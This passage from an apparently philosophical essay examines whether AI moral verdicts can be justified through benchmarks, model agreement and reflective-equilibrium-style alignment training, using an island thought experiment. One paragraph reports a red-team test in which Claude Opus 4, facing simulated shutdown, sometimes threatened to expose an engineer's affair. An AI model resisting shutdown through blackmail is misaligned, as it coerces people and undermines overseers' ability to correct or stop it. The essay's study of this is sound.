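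Competence matters because nobody can test a machine on every case it will meet. A child who has memorised the answers to fifty sums may get all fifty right and still fail the next one, which a child who can multiply would probably get right. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the authors works, the article says that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

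But the definition of competence is disputed. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* says that different benchmarks define it differently and therefore reach different conclusions about the same kind of system. Greta meets part of Haas and colleagues' definition, since she has a stable moral outlook and reaches her verdicts for the reasons she gives. She fails it only if ancestry isn't morally relevant, and the tester would have to judge whether it is.

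*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring a model's competence by structural conditions, rather than by comparison with people, before anyone decides which values it should have. This might reveal that a model has no consistent outlook, which would be a good reason not to rely on it. But if the conditions don't specify who or what matters, a model with Greta's values could presumably meet them, and we could then expect it to apply those values predictably in new cases.

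### Other subjects and other machines

A machine's record in other subjects, such as chemistry, may not be good evidence that its moral verdicts are true. *MoReBench* found that models' results on tests of mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well they did at moral reasoning. Its scores don't measure how often moral verdicts are true, so skill in those subjects could still be connected to getting the verdicts right. But the difference in training is a reason to doubt it. Developers can train a model in mathematics on answers that any competent person can check, whereas they train it in ethics largely on people's preferences. If those people are wrong about outsiders, a more capable model may simply become better at predicting their mistakes.

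Agnes could also ask several models her question and see whether they agree. Suppose three models each get 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are independent. By the same arithmetic as for Agnes and Ruth, an answer they all give is about 98 per cent likely to be right. If they always make the same mistakes, it is only 80 per cent likely. Models from different companies are probably somewhere in between, since their developers train them on overlapping collections of text and often use similar methods afterwards. The 13 models that all used the language of the highest moral stages are therefore much weaker evidence than 13 strangers who reached the same view separately. Agreement between models that had learned from very different communities would be stronger evidence, but the island's model and Agnes's would then disagree about outsiders.

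### Reflective equilibrium for machines

Brophy suggests that developers can justify a model's moral behaviour by appealing to the process they used to produce it. He thinks the training of language models already resembles wide reflective equilibrium, and that developers should bring it closer to that method. His proposal concerns alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave in accordance with human values.

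On his account, the text a model first learns from is like a person's unfiltered moral judgments. Raters' preferences are like considered judgments, because people have selected them with more care. The model's resulting tendencies are like principles, and the constitution, ethical theories and scientific knowledge are like background theories. Developers repeatedly compare these elements and change the model when its replies conflict with the others.

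Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, provides counterexamples, as the man with the knife did for Agnes. In a 2025 Anthropic test, the model Claude Opus 4 faced a simulated shutdown and sometimes threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair. Brophy takes this to show that a model can behave well in ordinary conversations and still have faults that appear only in harder cases.

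He admits that the comparison has limits. He thinks a language model has no convictions to reflect on, so its designers have to do the reflecting. They may also care more about safe behaviour than about true moral beliefs. As he understood Anthropic's method in 2025, the constitution stayed fixed while the model changed to fit it, whereas Agnes could change either her principle or her verdict about the knife when the two conflicted.

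Brophy therefore wants developers to be willing to revise the constitution too. He also suggests having models with different moral perspectives argue, asking a model to reconsider earlier verdicts, and collecting feedback from many communities. These are sensible ideas, since a constitution might contain a mistake like Agnes's "always", which developers would discover only by trying it on cases.

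But Brophy also thinks the process could give a model's verdicts some of the justification that reflective equilibrium gives a person's. One problem is that he counts the constitution among both the principles and the background theories. If the same document supplies both, their agreement adds no support, a problem Daniels's independence constraint was meant to prevent. Another is that the verdicts might still be false even if the process did justify them.

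Suppose the islanders build a language model. They train it on their library, have their neighbours rate its replies, and write a constitution that includes the principle about ancestry. During red-teaming, a tester describes a crying child of the wrong ancestry, and the model replies that somebody ought to comfort him. The islanders treat this as a fault, so they rate such replies badly and add a clause about children to the constitution. After several more rounds, the model's verdicts fit the constitution and the islanders' theories about persons and society, and match the raters' answers on 97 of 100 questions.

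The model passes by the islanders' standards. It gives the same verdicts when they reword the questions, it makes no factual mistakes, and the island's philosophers rate its reasons highly. Brophy recommends a willingness to revise, but here that has only helped to remove the model's one decent reply. He answers the objection that people could reach several equilibria by saying that we can compare them on criteria such as scope, simplicity and fit with the facts. But the islanders' equilibrium could do well on all of these.

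Having models argue from different perspectives wouldn't necessarily help either. The islanders could have a model that maximises happiness debate one that defends rights, with both considering only islanders. Feedback from other communities would make more difference, but Greta thinks outsiders have no claim to be heard.

Agnes could find out with one question that the island's model approves of killing outsiders, and she could reasonably refuse to let it advise anyone in her town. She would be checking its answer against her own moral judgment, just as the islanders would use theirs if they tested the model she asked about the diaries. She can't check that model's answer about the diaries this way, because she asked only when she couldn't decide for herself.
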